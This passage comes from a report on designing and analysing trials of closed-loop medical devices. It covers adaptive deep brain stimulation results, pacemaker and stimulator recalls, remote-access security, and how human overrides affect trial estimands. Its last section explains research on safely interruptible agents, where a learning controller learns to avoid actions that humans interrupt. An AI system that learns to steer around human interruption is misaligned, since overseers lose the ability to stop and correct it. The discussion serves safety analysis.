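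The main results come from 45 people in the primary group, which excluded 17 participants with a newer form of directional stimulation. Participants recorded their symptoms in diaries every half hour. "Good on time" below means time with symptoms controlled and no troublesome dyskinesia.

| | Dual threshold | Single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 40 | 35 |
| Change in good on time, compared with constant stimulation | +1.3 hours a day | +0.6 hours a day |
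| Change in off time | −1.6 hours a day | −0.7 hours a day |
| Met the trial's definition of success | 91% | 79% |
| The same, including people who found the mode unacceptable during set-up | 79% | 64% |
| Preferred it to constant stimulation | 28 of 40 | 22 of 33 |

The definition of success was lenient. A participant met it if their good on time was at most two hours a day less than on constant stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that the original definition allowed a loss of up to one standard deviation. The FDA found a statistical flaw in the original definition, and the replacement came too late for a formal test of the main result.

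The average gain in dual-threshold mode is more persuasive because it exceeds an hour a day, which is enough to matter to patients. But individual results varied a lot, and Koeglsperger and colleagues count 22 people who did better in that mode and 13 who did worse.

Participants also knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, although not which mode. They had just had weeks of careful adjustment, and Koeglsperger and colleagues suggest that reprogramming an ordinary stimulator often brings similar gains. A fairer comparison would give constant stimulation the same amount of adjustment and not tell participants which treatment they were getting.

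### Who paused and who left

Investigators told participants to pause adaptive stimulation whenever they felt it wasn't working well, and then contact the clinic. Pausing returned them to their previous constant settings. The regulatory review therefore includes a count of how often people used a stop. Most closed-loop trials lack such a count.

| Phase | People in the phase | People with stimulation-related adverse events | People who paused because of such events |
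|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up and adjustment | 70 | 39 | 25 |
| Evaluation | 60 | 17 | 7 |
| Long-term follow-up | 59 | 17 | 9 |
| Extended access | 54 | 15 | 4 |

The pause control was important while clinicians were still finding suitable settings. About a third of participants used it during this set-up period, and far fewer needed it afterwards. The counts include only pauses linked to a recorded adverse event, so they may miss short pauses that nobody reported.

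The most common stimulation-related problems were worsening Parkinson's symptoms and dyskinesia. Only 4 of the 85 participants had any such problem before adaptive stimulation began. This comparison is somewhat biased against the adaptive mode, because participants joined with constant settings that already suited them, and the trial counted complaints that led to reprogramming as adverse events. Still, switching from stable constant stimulation to adaptive stimulation brought a period of disruption.

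Fifteen participants had serious adverse events over the whole trial. One participant had two events that investigators linked to the device, a fall and a spinal fracture, both during extended access. One participant died after choking, which investigators judged unrelated to the device or the stimulation.

Thirty-four people left the study, 12 of them because clinicians couldn't find a usable signal or set up an adaptive mode. According to the individual reasons listed, eight left because adaptive stimulation suited them poorly or wasn't clearly better. (The review counts six people in a narrower category, "better on" constant stimulation.) Two of the eight left during set-up. The other six left after the evaluation phase and made up 10% of the 60 people who had entered it.

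In the trial, 44 of 45 people in the primary group chose to stay on adaptive stimulation for long-term follow-up, but anyone who preferred constant stimulation had to leave the study. Choosing constant stimulation therefore also meant giving up regular visits and an investigational treatment, and the trial stopped following the people for whom the adaptive mode had failed. Letting them return to constant stimulation and remain in the study would have shown how they fared.

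A smaller study, *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, tested the commercial dual-threshold mode in eight unblinded patients. Overall well-being improved on average, and six patients stayed on the adaptive mode. With so few patients, this result is compatible with ADAPT-PD, but it suggests that patients may return to constant stimulation more often in ordinary care.

### Limits, handsets and magnets

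Control of an implant is divided between the people involved and the device.

| Who or what | What it can do | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician with a programmer | Set the current limits, thresholds, speed of change and constant fallback level | Needs a connection to the implant |
| Patient with a handset | Pause adaptive control, or adjust stimulation where the clinician allows it | Can't go beyond the clinician's limits |
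| Implant | Return to constant stimulation if interference overwhelms the signal | Can't detect side effects that leave the signal unchanged |
| Magnet, on the NeuroPace | Suspend treatment while held within an inch of the implant | Treatment resumes when the magnet is removed |

Many handsets also let patients choose between programs prepared by the clinician or switch stimulation off. Pausing adaptive mode, by contrast, leaves the constant current running. The handset should make this difference obvious, because a frightened, stiff patient could easily choose the wrong option.

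A magnet needs no battery, password or working screen, so a relative or a paramedic can use it. But the clinician can disable the magnet function during programming, and someone has to hold or tape the magnet in place to keep treatment off. Before the participant goes home, the trial team should check that the function is enabled and give the family a spare magnet.

The NeuroPace also delivers at most five treatments per detected event, then waits until the detection signal clears. The clinician can limit the number of stimulation episodes per day. If the battery runs too low or the device finds an internal error it can't correct, it stops treatment. The Percept's safe state is instead a return to constant current, because the patient depends on stimulation throughout the day.

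### Why constant stimulation is usually safer than none

Participants in ADAPT-PD had lived with their constant settings before the trial, so returning to them carried little uncertainty. Switching stimulation off would have removed a treatment that was controlling their symptoms. Earlier adaptive systems could temporarily lower the current to zero, and in at least one study symptoms sometimes returned. Stanslaski and colleagues give this as the reason for setting a minimum current that still provided acceptable relief.

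Longer interruptions in stimulation are more dangerous. Tremor can return within minutes, while stiffness and slowness may build up over hours. Neurologists have described a rare withdrawal syndrome, mostly in people with long-standing Parkinson's whose battery failed or whose infected device had to be removed. Patients develop extreme rigidity, fever and confusion, levodopa may not help enough, and some have died. The best treatment is usually to restore stimulation quickly. This evidence comes from individual cases, so it can't establish how often the syndrome occurs, but it is a strong reason not to turn stimulation off by default when a signal is bad.

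Low batteries deserve as much attention as faulty algorithms. In ADAPT-PD, the dual-threshold mode extended estimated battery life by a median of 5%, while the single-threshold mode shortened it by 4%. Results varied between patients, so clinicians need to check the estimate for each one.

Returning to constant stimulation isn't safe in every case. If the current is causing confusion or abnormal behaviour, a constant level may prolong the problem. Medication doses may also have changed since the clinician chose that level. ADAPT-PD followed some participants for well over a year, long enough for the disease to progress. The trial team should test the fallback level at scheduled visits, with the patient on their current medication.

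### An evening at home

In this made-up case, a man in a trial of the Percept's dual-threshold mode becomes stiff at 7:30 p.m. and nearly falls on his way to the bathroom. His wife is with him, and the neurologist has gone home.

The man can feel his symptoms and see on the handset that adaptive control is running. His wife notices that he is shuffling and slow to answer. The implant measures the beta signal but can't detect the near-fall. The neurologist sees none of this as it happens, because the Percept stores ten-minute averages of signal and current for clinicians to retrieve later.

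The man first uses the handset to save a 30-second recording of his brain activity, to help the clinic work out what happened. He then pauses adaptive control, and the implant returns to its constant setting. If he were too stiff to use the handset, his wife could do both. She checks his pill box and finds that he took his seven o'clock levodopa, which may not have started working yet.

By half past eight he is only slightly better, so she phones the trial's on-call physician. The physician asks whether the handset shows stimulation is on and whether he has a fever, is confused or has hit his head. A sudden loss of stimulation with severe rigidity, a fever with confusion, or a head injury would mean going to hospital immediately. One ADAPT-PD participant fractured their skull in a fall and had bleeding in and around the brain, although the investigator thought stimulation was unlikely to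 be the cause.

He has none of these signs, so the physician tells him to stay on constant stimulation overnight. She can't see his brain signal or reset his thresholds over the phone, but she can talk him through any adjustment the handset allows, such as a small increase in current. His wife agrees to stay with him when he walks and to call again if he gets worse.

At the clinic the next day, the physician compares the stored signal with the current and the saved recording.

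| What the data show | Likely explanation | What the physician might do |
|---|---|---|
| High signal, current at the upper limit | He needed more treatment than the limit allowed | Review his medication and test whether a higher limit is safe |
| Low signal, current at the lower limit | The signal did not reflect his symptoms | Raise the lower limit, change the signal or stay on constant stimulation |
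| Signal rises with movement in a live test | Movement is producing false readings | Choose another signal or stay on constant stimulation |

The stored averages suit the dual-threshold mode much better than the single-threshold mode, which can change the current hundreds of times in ten minutes. If the physician suspects a damaged wire, she also needs to test the electrodes, and repairing the wire would require surgery.

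In ADAPT-PD, staff recorded 132 unscheduled visits for stimulation-related events, an average of nearly two for each person who reached set-up. Some adjustment visits took place remotely, and staff resolved one event by phone.

### When the patient can't recognise the problem

The labelling for Medtronic's stimulators lists mania-like elation, disinhibition, apathy, depression and suicidal thoughts among the possible effects. A patient who is stiff knows that something is wrong, but one who has become unusually elated or impulsive may feel better than ever and see no reason to pause stimulation. An apathetic patient may recognise the change but not care enough to report it.

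ADAPT-PD recorded only a few stimulation-related psychiatric events, including apathy, depressed mood and impulse-control problems, and no suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This is only partly reassuring, because the trial excluded people with severe depressive symptoms and would have missed changes that neither the participant nor the staff noticed.

Koeglsperger and colleagues report that about 45% of participants preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less good "on" time with it. Some may have valued steadier symptoms or fewer side effects, which the diary didn't capture, so their preference isn't evidence of poor judgement. Neither a patient's satisfaction nor the diary is enough to decide whether the device is working well.

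In a depression trial, the illness can affect the judgement the patient needs to oversee the device. A participant who is relapsing may decide that nothing will help and not call. Trial staff should therefore contact participants on a fixed schedule and ask about sleep, spending and risky behaviour as well as mood.

A caregiver can notice changes that the patient misses and can operate the handset if the patient is unable to. Under Medtronic's labelling, the system is unsuitable for people who can't use the patient device themselves and don't have the necessary help. Someone who lives alone might manage well on ordinary days but have nobody to help during an episode of confusion.

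Letting a caregiver control a patient's brain stimulation is uncomfortable, and the caregiver may have their own interests. A tired spouse might prefer a setting that keeps the patient quieter but apathetic. The patient should decide in advance, while well, who may pause adaptive control and which signs would justify it. The caregiver could be allowed to return the device to constant stimulation and call the clinic, but not to try new settings.

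The plan also has to cover a patient who objects. If a man who seems manic refuses to pause, his wife shouldn't have to take the handset from him. She should call the physician, who can assess whether he can still make the decision and whether he needs emergency care. The earlier agreement is useful evidence of what he wanted, but it can't settle every dispute.

### Remote control and security

If the neurologist had been able to connect to the implant from home, she could have checked the man's signal that evening instead of the next day. Some stimulators already allow this. Abbott's NeuroSphere Virtual Clinic lets clinicians adjust the company's brain stimulators over the internet during a video appointment. Remote access is most valuable to people who live far from a specialist or are too unwell to travel.

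It also gives an intruder another way to reach the implant. Security researchers have shown in laboratories that they could send unauthorised commands to some implants. An attacker who raised the current might cause confusion or involuntary movements, and one who switched it off might leave the patient unable to move. NeuroPace's pooled database raises a further concern because, if updates to the control rules one day go out to many implants, a mistake in an update or an attack on it could affect many patients at once.

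The benefits of remote access are easier to estimate than the risk of an attack. ADAPT-PD's 132 unscheduled visits show that patients often need adjustments, but nobody can give a reliable probability of an attack. Banning remote access would leave patients with this problem, so it seems better to restrict remote commands according to how much harm each could cause.

Reading the signal, battery level and current settings can't directly injure the patient, although the data need protection. Returning from adaptive to constant stimulation is also relatively safe, because even if an attacker sent the command, the patient would normally go back to a setting they had already tolerated. Remote changes within the existing limits on electrical current carry more risk, so the patient or caregiver should have to approve the session on the handset, with the physician watching by video.

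Raising the upper limit or switching stimulation off should require a clinic visit, at least during a trial. The implant should enforce these restrictions, because an attacker who took over the clinic's software could bypass any limits set only in that software. The handset's pause should work without the internet, so that a network failure can't keep the patient in adaptive mode.

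## Implant recalls involving a pacemaker's safety mode and a stimulator's MRI mode

When participants in ADAPT-PD paused adaptive stimulation, their implants returned to a setting they had already lived with, and they could switch back later. In each of two recalls of marketed implants, one of these two protections failed. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers could enter a backup mode that harmed some patients, and some people with Abbott nerve stimulators could not turn treatment back on after an MRI scan.

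The FDA put both recalls in Class I, its most serious category. A recall of this kind can be a warning or a software update, and most patients kept their implants. Neither device was an AI system and neither recall came from a clinical trial, but the recalls are useful here because so many people had these implants that rare failures of the stop and fallback functions became visible.

### How a battery fault triggered Safety Mode

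A pacemaker senses the heart's own beats through a wire called a lead and sends a small electrical pulse if a beat doesn't arrive in time. Some patients' hearts beat adequately without it for a while, but patients who are pacemaker-dependent may have no useful heartbeat if the pulses stop.

According to Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024), a letter to doctors dated 12 December, the Accolade fault began in the factory, where some workers processed part of the battery in a way that left too much lithium salt in it. The affected devices dated from before September 2018 and made up about 13% of the Accolade family. As such a battery ages, its internal resistance can rise. It can still power pacing, but its voltage dips when the pacemaker does something more demanding, usually sending data by radio. If the voltage falls too low, the device resets. After three resets in 48 hours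 it enters Safety Mode, typically when four years or less of battery life remain.

A routine check could therefore set off the fault. About 70% of the Safety Mode events occurred while clinic staff were reading the device, when help was nearby. Boston Scientific nevertheless advised doctors to continue remote monitoring. For patients who would be at risk in Safety Mode, it recommended replacing an affected pacemaker once the battery had four years left.

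### Why the backup pacing could cause harm

Safety Mode paces the lower chambers of the heart at 72.5 beats a minute, so it waits about 0.83 seconds for a beat before sending a pulse. It detects beats by unipolar sensing, which measures the voltage between the tip of the lead, inside the heart, and the pacemaker's metal case, in the chest. Unipolar sensing also picks up electrical signals from nearby muscles, especially at the very sensitive setting Safety Mode uses.

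When a pacemaker-dependent woman pushes herself up from a chair, the device may mistake the electrical activity of her chest muscles for heartbeats and withhold its pulses, and she may faint. *Safety of a pacemaker mode intended to protect patients*, a 2025 conference abstract by Bahbah, Hauser and colleagues, reports that Boston Scientific acknowledged in 2023 pauses of about 20 seconds, after problems with its older Ingenio pacemakers.

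The fallback still relied on a sensor whose reading was easy to contaminate. Pacing without sensing would avoid the problem, but a pulse at the wrong moment in the heart's own rhythm can occasionally trigger a dangerous arrhythmia. Safety Mode switches to pacing without sensing when it detects electrical noise, but the reported pauses suggest that it misses some bursts of muscle activity.

Other patients can be harmed even if the pulses continue. Those who need the upper and lower chambers to beat in sequence lose that coordination, and their heart failure may worsen. The strong pulses can also make the chest muscles or diaphragm twitch.

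Boston Scientific cautions that doctors can't reliably identify the vulnerable patients by asking them to tense their muscles in the clinic. Patients can't check which mode their device is in, either. According to the FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), only a clinic visit or the company's remote monitoring system can identify Safety Mode.

### A permanent response to a temporary fault

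According to the FDA's *Pacemaker Recall* notice, no one can reprogram a pacemaker in Safety Mode or return it to normal operation, so a surgeon has to replace it. Safety Mode was probably designed this way because it exists for failures of critical components. If the main processor or memory is damaged, a device that still accepts commands might do something worse than pace at a fixed rate.

That reasoning doesn't fit the Accolade fault well, because the voltage dipped only during demanding tasks and normal pacing functions were otherwise intact. Boston Scientific's later remedy suggests that a much milder fallback was possible. In August 2025 the company released software that tests the battery every day and warns the clinic if its resistance is rising. The software also turns off the wireless link before it can cause repeated resets, so the patient loses remote monitoring but keeps the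 pacing their doctor chose.

Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (September 2025) disclosed that the first version of the software left some automatic radio wake-ups running, which could still trigger Safety Mode. A magnet near the implant could also make a healthy battery fail the test, and the device would then shut off its wireless link unnecessarily.

A second version, released in March 2026, corrected both problems, according to Boston Scientific's *Urgent Medical Device Correction* (2026). Cardiovascular Business' *Boston Scientific pacemakers recalled again* reports that the correction covers more than 1.4 million devices. Each device needs a clinic visit for the update. Reading the implant with a handheld wand in the clinic can still trigger Safety Mode if the patient is pacemaker-dependent, has no remote monitoring, and has one of the larger-battery models with three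 years or less of battery life left. Those models also have a 7.6% chance of needing early replacement because the battery test has shut off the wireless link.

If that happens to a remotely monitored patient, the clinic doesn't get an alert. The patient's name appears on a list of unmonitored patients after 14 days, so somebody has to check the list.

### What the injury and death counts mean

The published counts measure different things. The last row comes from the FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, its notice about the 2026 update.

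| Date or source | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, Boston Scientific | 697 | Confirmed malfunctions among about 203,000 devices |
| FDA notice on the December 2024 recall | 832 injuries, 2 deaths | Reports received |
| September 2025, Boston Scientific | 1,360 | Safety Mode events caused by the battery problem, among about 1.84 million devices distributed |
| 18 March 2026, FDA | 2,557 serious injuries, 4 deaths | Reports "associated with this issue" |

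The count of 2,557 injuries doesn't show how many people the fault hurt. Boston Scientific describes early replacement as the most common outcome, and the FDA does not break down the total. If companies reported replacement operations as serious injuries, many of these patients may never have fainted. Some may not have had a device in Safety Mode, because the FDA warns that the new battery alert can be oversensitive and lead to premature removals. The death count has similar limits. Boston Scientific stated that the first two patients were pacemaker-dependent and died after their devices entered Safety Mode outside a clinic, which makes a causal link plausible but doesn't prove it. The actual number of deaths could also be higher than reported, since doctors may attribute a sudden death in an elderly heart patient to heart disease without checking the pacemaker.

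Boston Scientific cites a study by Caughron and colleagues of American veterans' hospitals, in which 52% of at-risk patients whose pacemakers entered Safety Mode had major complications, such as fainting, a fall with injury, a pause in the heartbeat or death. Safety Mode was rare across the Accolade family but often harmful when it occurred in a patient who depended on pacing.

Bahbah and colleagues compared Safety Mode with two other manufacturers' backup modes, using reports in an FDA database from 2014 to 2024. Of 648 major events, 537 involved Safety Mode. Boston Scientific's battery problems may simply have put more patients in that mode, so the count doesn't establish that it is more dangerous for each patient who enters it. Reports described withheld pulses or false sensing in 204 of the 354 fainting episodes in Safety Mode, but in none of the 71 in the other two companies' modes.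 This is stronger evidence because a difference in the number of devices can't easily explain it, although doctors may have written fuller reports about a well-known problem.

The danger was known before 2024. The Heart Rhythm Society's account of a 2021 advisory on Boston Scientific pacemakers lists the same fixed settings and the same risk that muscle signals would interrupt pacing.

### Stuck in MRI mode

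Abbott's Infinity implants stimulate the brain, and its Proclaim implants stimulate the spinal cord or nearby nerves, often for chronic pain. Before an MRI scan, the patient uses an app on an iPhone or iPod to put the implant into MRI mode, which turns stimulation off. After the scan, the patient uses the same app to turn stimulation back on.

In some patients, the stimulator stopped as intended but then failed to restart. The FDA's *Abbott Medical Recalls Proclaim and Infinity IPGs* explains that the phone or iPod could lose its connection to the implant during MRI mode. This had happened after someone updated Apple's operating system, updated or deleted the app, or removed the implant from the list of Bluetooth devices. The clinic's programmer could end MRI mode only if staff had already paired it with that implant and the pairing still worked. Otherwise, the FDA saw no other way to end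 it, and the patient might need surgery to replace a working generator.

Abbott wrote to surgeons on 18 July 2023. The recall covered 155,028 devices in the United States, distributed between November 2015 and June 2023. Fierce Biotech counted more than 197,000 in the FDA's recall database, a total that may include devices in other countries.

By the time of the FDA's 2023 notice, there had been 186 reported incidents, 73 reported injuries and no reported deaths. The FDA did not say how many of the injuries were operations and how many were a return of pain or other symptoms. Dividing 186 by 155,028 gives about 0.12%, but this is not the risk of getting stuck in MRI mode, because only people who used that mode could get stuck and nobody has published how many people used it.

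The remedy consisted mainly of instructions. Patients were told to install the latest app before entering MRI mode, and not to delete the pairing or lose the phone while in it. Clinics were told to turn off automatic operating system updates on their programmers. In a letter to patients that September, Abbott (2023) also told anyone who lost the connection to call immediately, because further troubleshooting might restore it. These measures probably prevent some cases, but they do little for a patient who accidentally loses the phone while the implant is in MRI mode.

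If treatment stops, a patient with a spinal stimulator may be in severe pain until it resumes, and one with Parkinson's disease may become stiff and immobile. The FDA notes that Parkinson's patients face higher risks from every operation.

### Testing the fallback in patients who depend on it

A sponsor can't wait for an implant's fallback to occur naturally in a trial. Even in the worst-affected type of Accolade pacemaker, only about 0.2% had entered Safety Mode six years after implantation. At that rate, the expected number of events among 200 patients followed for six years is 0.4, and the most likely number is zero. The team therefore has to trigger the fallback and include the patients who would do worst if it failed, because Safety Mode would have looked harmless if tested only in people whose hearts beat well on their own.

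This test is impossible if the fallback is irreversible, because each participant would need a new implant afterwards. The nearest substitute is to temporarily copy the fallback settings into the normal mode. For a pacemaker, the patient would walk, lift and get out of bed on a monitored ward for a day or so, with external pacing ready, because a few minutes of tensing muscles in a clinic would not be enough.

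### Making the stop reversible

The implant should return to normal treatment once the cause of a stop has gone, unless there is evidence that normal operation has become more dangerous than the fallback. A corrupted memory might justify staying in the fallback, but a brief voltage dip doesn't. If the designers need a permanent fallback, the physician should be able to choose its main settings for each patient in advance. The implant can store these settings in a separate, protected part of its memory and use factory settings only if the stored ones are damaged.

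For MRI mode, a timer could restart stimulation after, say, twelve hours, even if the patient's phone no longer works. If the scan were long delayed, stimulation might restart inside the scanner, so staff would have to check the remaining time just before the scan. This seems a smaller risk than leaving someone without treatment until they can have surgery.

How easy it is to restart a device should depend on why it was stopped. A patient who switched off stimulation for a scan can safely turn it back on. If a physician stopped the device because she thought it was causing harm, restarting it should require her approval.

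### A second way to reach the implant

Abbott's patients had a second route, the clinic's programmer, but both routes relied on a stored Bluetooth pairing, and an Apple software update could disrupt either one. A spare phone would help a participant who lost the first one, but not if an update had broken the app on both.

A better backup uses a different connection and requires no earlier pairing. For example, staff can still read an Accolade pacemaker with a wand held over the chest after its wireless link has shut off. The security risk is limited because an attacker would have to get very close to the patient to misuse such a connection. Any hospital near the participant should be able to get the equipment, because a person stuck without stimulation may be too ill to travel to the trial centre.

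Before the first implantation, the trial team could delete the app and the pairing, hand a colleague a new phone and time how long it takes to restore treatment on a test device. They should repeat the exercise after each major update to the phone's operating system.

### Planning for replacement surgery

Some Accolade models now have a 7.6% chance of needing early replacement. In a trial of 100 people whose implants carried the same risk, about eight would need an extra operation. The protocol should name the surgical team, require a compatible spare in stock and state who pays. Participants should learn of this risk before they consent.

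Replacing a pacemaker can itself be dangerous while the device is in Safety Mode. In this mode, the pacemaker's case is part of the electrical circuit, so pacing stops when the surgeon lifts the case out of the chest. Electric tools used to control bleeding can interrupt pacing even earlier. A pacemaker-dependent patient therefore needs another source of pacing before the operation begins. The surgeon may also have little time to prepare, because a battery with this fault may not last through the usual three-month reserve. A participant whose brain stimulator is stuck in MRI mode needs a different plan that covers how to adjust their medication and who stays with them until surgery.

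Replacing every suspect implant early would expose many people to surgery for a fault that might never appear. Boston Scientific now advises against replacing an Accolade device before tests confirm high battery resistance. An investigational implant needs a similar threshold for replacement, and someone to keep applying it after the trial closes. The Accolade fault typically appeared years after implantation, by which time a small sponsor may have gone out of business. An ethics committee could therefore require the sponsor to set aside money for monitoring and replacement before the first operation.

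## How overrides affect trial results and learning algorithms

A physician's timely override can protect the patient from harm, but researchers then can't observe what the controller's dose would have done. The trial therefore measures the combined performance of the controller and its supervisors, and its results may not hold at another hospital that uses the same software with different supervisors.

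### The same controller under different supervisors

Suppose a closed-loop controller would cause 50 dangerous episodes in 1,000 patients if nobody intervened. The trial's physicians prevent 40 of them, so the trial records 10. Busier supervisors elsewhere might prevent only 20, leaving 30. If manual dosing causes 25 episodes per 1,000 patients, the comparison looks like this:

| Supervision | Episodes prevented | Episodes remaining | Compared with manual dosing |
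|---|---|---|---|
| Trial physicians | 40 | 10 | 15 fewer |
| Busier supervisors | 20 | 30 | 5 more |
| None | 0 | 50 | 25 more |

With these figures, the controller is better than manual dosing only if supervisors prevent more than half of the episodes it would cause. A hospital can't tell from the trial's 10 episodes alone whether its own supervisors would do that. It also needs to know how often the trial physicians intervened, how many patients each one watched and what training they had. Supervision is probably better in a trial than in ordinary care, because the investigators choose and train the staff, and the staff know that others will review their decisions.

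### What the trial sets out to estimate

A trial's *estimand* is the exact treatment effect it aims to estimate. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) asks sponsors to define the estimand before they design the trial. ICH wrote the addendum for medicines, but its reasoning also applies to closed-loop devices.

An *intercurrent event* is something that happens after treatment starts and affects how researchers can interpret later measurements or whether those measurements exist. ICH's examples include stopping the assigned treatment and giving an additional one, which closely resemble a stop and an override. Withdrawal from the trial is a different problem because it leaves missing data.

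Under what ICH calls the *treatment policy strategy*, researchers use every patient's outcome whether or not anyone intervened. In the example, this gives 10 episodes. The analysis keeps the randomised groups intact and needs few assumptions if researchers follow patients after an override or stop. Otherwise, they may have to assume that patients taken off the controller would have fared like those who stayed on it, which ICH says is often implausible. ADAPT-PD had this weakness in its long-term phase because people who preferred constant stimulation had to leave the study.

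The strategy also works for interventions that nobody predicted, such as when the clinician in the Stanford study shook a volunteer awake. *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of unresolved points about the addendum, records the view that this is unique to the strategy, because researchers using any other have to name each kind of event.

A *hypothetical strategy* estimates what would have happened without the overrides. Suppose the trial physicians intervened in 100 patients. Researchers could replay those cases in a computer model without the interventions and count the dangerous episodes. If the model predicts 40, adding the 10 other episodes gives an estimated total of 50 without supervision. But if the true number in the replayed cases could be from 20 to 70, the total could be from 30 to 80. ICH warns that such estimates depend on strong assumptions.

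Researchers can use a tipping point analysis to find how wrong the model would have to be to change the conclusion. There were 25 episodes with manual dosing and 10 with the supervised controller, so the unsupervised controller would be worse than manual dosing if more than 15 of the 100 interventions prevented an episode. This conclusion is fairly robust, even though the figure of 50 is unreliable.

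The sponsor also has to specify the hypothetical scenario. "If no override had occurred" could mean that no physician was available or that the controller never needed correcting. The second reading makes the device look better than it is. A third scenario, supervision at an ordinary hospital's staffing level, is more useful to most buyers.

For a device that will always have a supervisor, I would make the treatment policy result the main one and define the treatment as the controller plus a stated level of supervision. A company that wants to reduce supervision later also needs the hypothetical estimate of what would have happened without overrides. That estimate is of practical use for a controller that may one day run unsupervised, although ICH doubts the value of asking what would have happened if patients who stopped a drug because of side effects had kept taking it.

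### Analyses that flatter the controller

Many trials aim to show only that a new treatment is not much worse than the old one, and in these the treatment policy strategy can mislead. If a controller would cause 40 episodes per 1,000 patients and manual dosing 20, but emergency staff prevent 80% of the episodes in both groups, only 8 and 4 occur. The difference shrinks from 20 to 4, so the controller might pass a trial that allows a difference of 10. ICH warns of the same effect when patients in drug trials stop treatment or take other medication.

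Dropping the patients who needed an override is worse, because it removes the controller's most difficult cases but leaves similar patients in the manual group, so the groups are no longer comparable. The effect is similar if the trial stops counting a patient's outcomes at the override. A good supervisor intervenes before the harm occurs, so a dangerous device could finish the trial with almost no recorded harm.

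### Counting overrides as failures

A sponsor could instead treat an override as a bad outcome in itself. ICH calls this a *composite variable strategy* and gives the example of counting a patient who stops a drug because of toxicity as a treatment failure. This approach prevents the sponsor from crediting the AI system with avoiding harm that human supervisors averted.

Counting overrides as failures also gives physicians a reason to avoid them. In the example, 10 patients had an episode and another 100 had an override, making 110 failures. Suppose physicians who want the device to succeed skip 40 of those overrides, and 10 of the 40 would have prevented an episode. The trial then records 60 overrides and 20 episodes, so the controller's result improves from 110 failures to 80 even though twice as many patients had an episode.

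The composite is also biased against the controller, because physicians sometimes override sound doses, and a patient on manual dosing has no controller to override. A better measure would count the same rescue actions in both groups, such as emergency glucose or help with breathing, and only when the patient met criteria written down beforehand. Trials can then report overrides beside the main result. ICH recommends reporting the number and timing of each kind of intercurrent event in each group.

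### Who can be blinded

The supervising physician usually has to know which patients are on the controller so that she can check its doses or switch it off. She may then watch those patients more closely or judge their symptoms more favorably.

Someone else should therefore assess the outcomes without knowing the assignment. In an anaesthesia trial, the assessor could receive the oxygen readings and the time the patient woke up, but not the dosing record, since a pump rate that changes every five seconds would reveal the controller. A different person should decide whether an override was justified, because that requires the dosing record. Separate assessors matter most for outcomes that involve judgement, such as confusion or pain, and less for a laboratory glucose value.

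Blinded assessment can't correct for extra bedside attention, which may have improved the closed-loop results in the two-hormone insulin trial described earlier. The protocol should set the same checks and the same emergency treatment thresholds for both groups.

### What to record at each override

The device can log its own doses and changes of mode, but it can't record why a person intervened. Tsipursky (2026), in *Real-Time Clinical Trials Need a Human Exception Log*, suggests a short entry for this purpose. It would contain the system's signal or recommendation, the relevant context, the name of the person who reviewed it, the action and the reason. If later events prove the decision wrong, staff add what changed. An entry in a blood-pressure trial might look like this:

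| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Controller's dose | 12 micrograms of norepinephrine a minute, software version 2.1 |
| Context | Arterial line reads 58 mmHg, arm cuff reads 72 |
| Person | The night physician, by name |
| Action | Halved the dose at 02:14 and moved the pressure sensor |
| Reason | Sensor too high, so the reading was too low |
| Added later | Line and cuff agreed by 02:20, automatic control resumed at 02:30 |

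Tsipursky, who runs a consultancy, was writing about trials that send data to regulators in real time. His opinion piece reports no test of the log. He wants staff to record only consequential events, chosen in advance, because routine entries would bury the important ones. A dosing trial can't follow this advice completely, since the analyses above require a complete count of overrides. The device could count every override and ask for a one-tap reason, and the physician could write a full entry only when she suspected a fault or thought the patient was in danger.

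### When the override rate changes

Suppose staff override a controller 20 times in its first 1,000 hours of automatic control. If it then runs for 250 hours a week, they should expect about five overrides a week. A protocol could require a review after any week with 11 or more. If the overrides were independent of each other, chance alone would produce such a week about once in 70 weeks. If the true rate doubled, about four weeks in ten would reach the threshold, so the team would probably notice within a few weeks. One difficult patient can account for several overrides, so reviewers should also count how many patients were involved.

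A rising override rate may reflect a failing sensor, sicker patients or a new group of nurses, so it should lead to a review before anyone considers using the legal powers to halt the trial. Breaking the count down by hospital, software version and reason would help separate these explanations. Tsipursky suggests using an existing safety or quality meeting for this. A single override that averted a likely death should trigger an immediate review, whatever the rate.

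Tsipursky points out that a falling override rate may mean that the system is improving or that people have stopped challenging it. The rate can also fall because staff keep the controller off for difficult patients, and leaving out such patients can skew CURATE.AI's acceptance rate in the same way.

### What interruptions can teach a controller

A controller that keeps learning during the trial may use the results of overrides to choose later doses. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this problem with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Going outside therefore earns roughly 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in, although its owner still considers the outside work more important.

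Whether a learning controller makes this mistake depends on how it updates its Q-values, or estimates of long-term success. Two common methods move the estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning target = reward + *d* × value of the best next dose

Sarsa target = reward + *d* × value of the dose actually given next

Here *d* is a number below 1 that gives later results less weight. Suppose an insulin controller gives a good dose and earns a reward of 0.5. The best next dose has a value of 8, but a nurse pauses the pump for a scan, and a pause has a value of 4. With *d* at 0.9, the target is 7.7 under Q-learning and 4.1 under Sarsa. After many scans, a controller using Sarsa would rate the good dose too low because nurses paused the pump after it.

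Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain assumptions. Sarsa doesn't, but it can be made safely interruptible by changing its update to use the dose the algorithm would have chosen itself. They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the dosing rule directly, can also be made safely interruptible.

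The proof is hard to apply to patients. It assumes a finite set of situations, each reachable from any other, and a system that tries every action in every situation infinitely often. A patient who dies can't return to an earlier situation, and no ethics committee would let a controller try every dose.

The proof also relies on a stop button that sometimes fails. If people always interrupt the system in a given situation, it may never learn what to do there, so the button works only with a certain probability, which rises towards 1. Under one schedule in the paper, the button could fail one time in ten after 100 visits to the same situation, and one time in a hundred after 10,000. Such failures are harmless in a simulation but unacceptable at a bedside, which is a good reason to finish this kind of learning before the first participant arrives.

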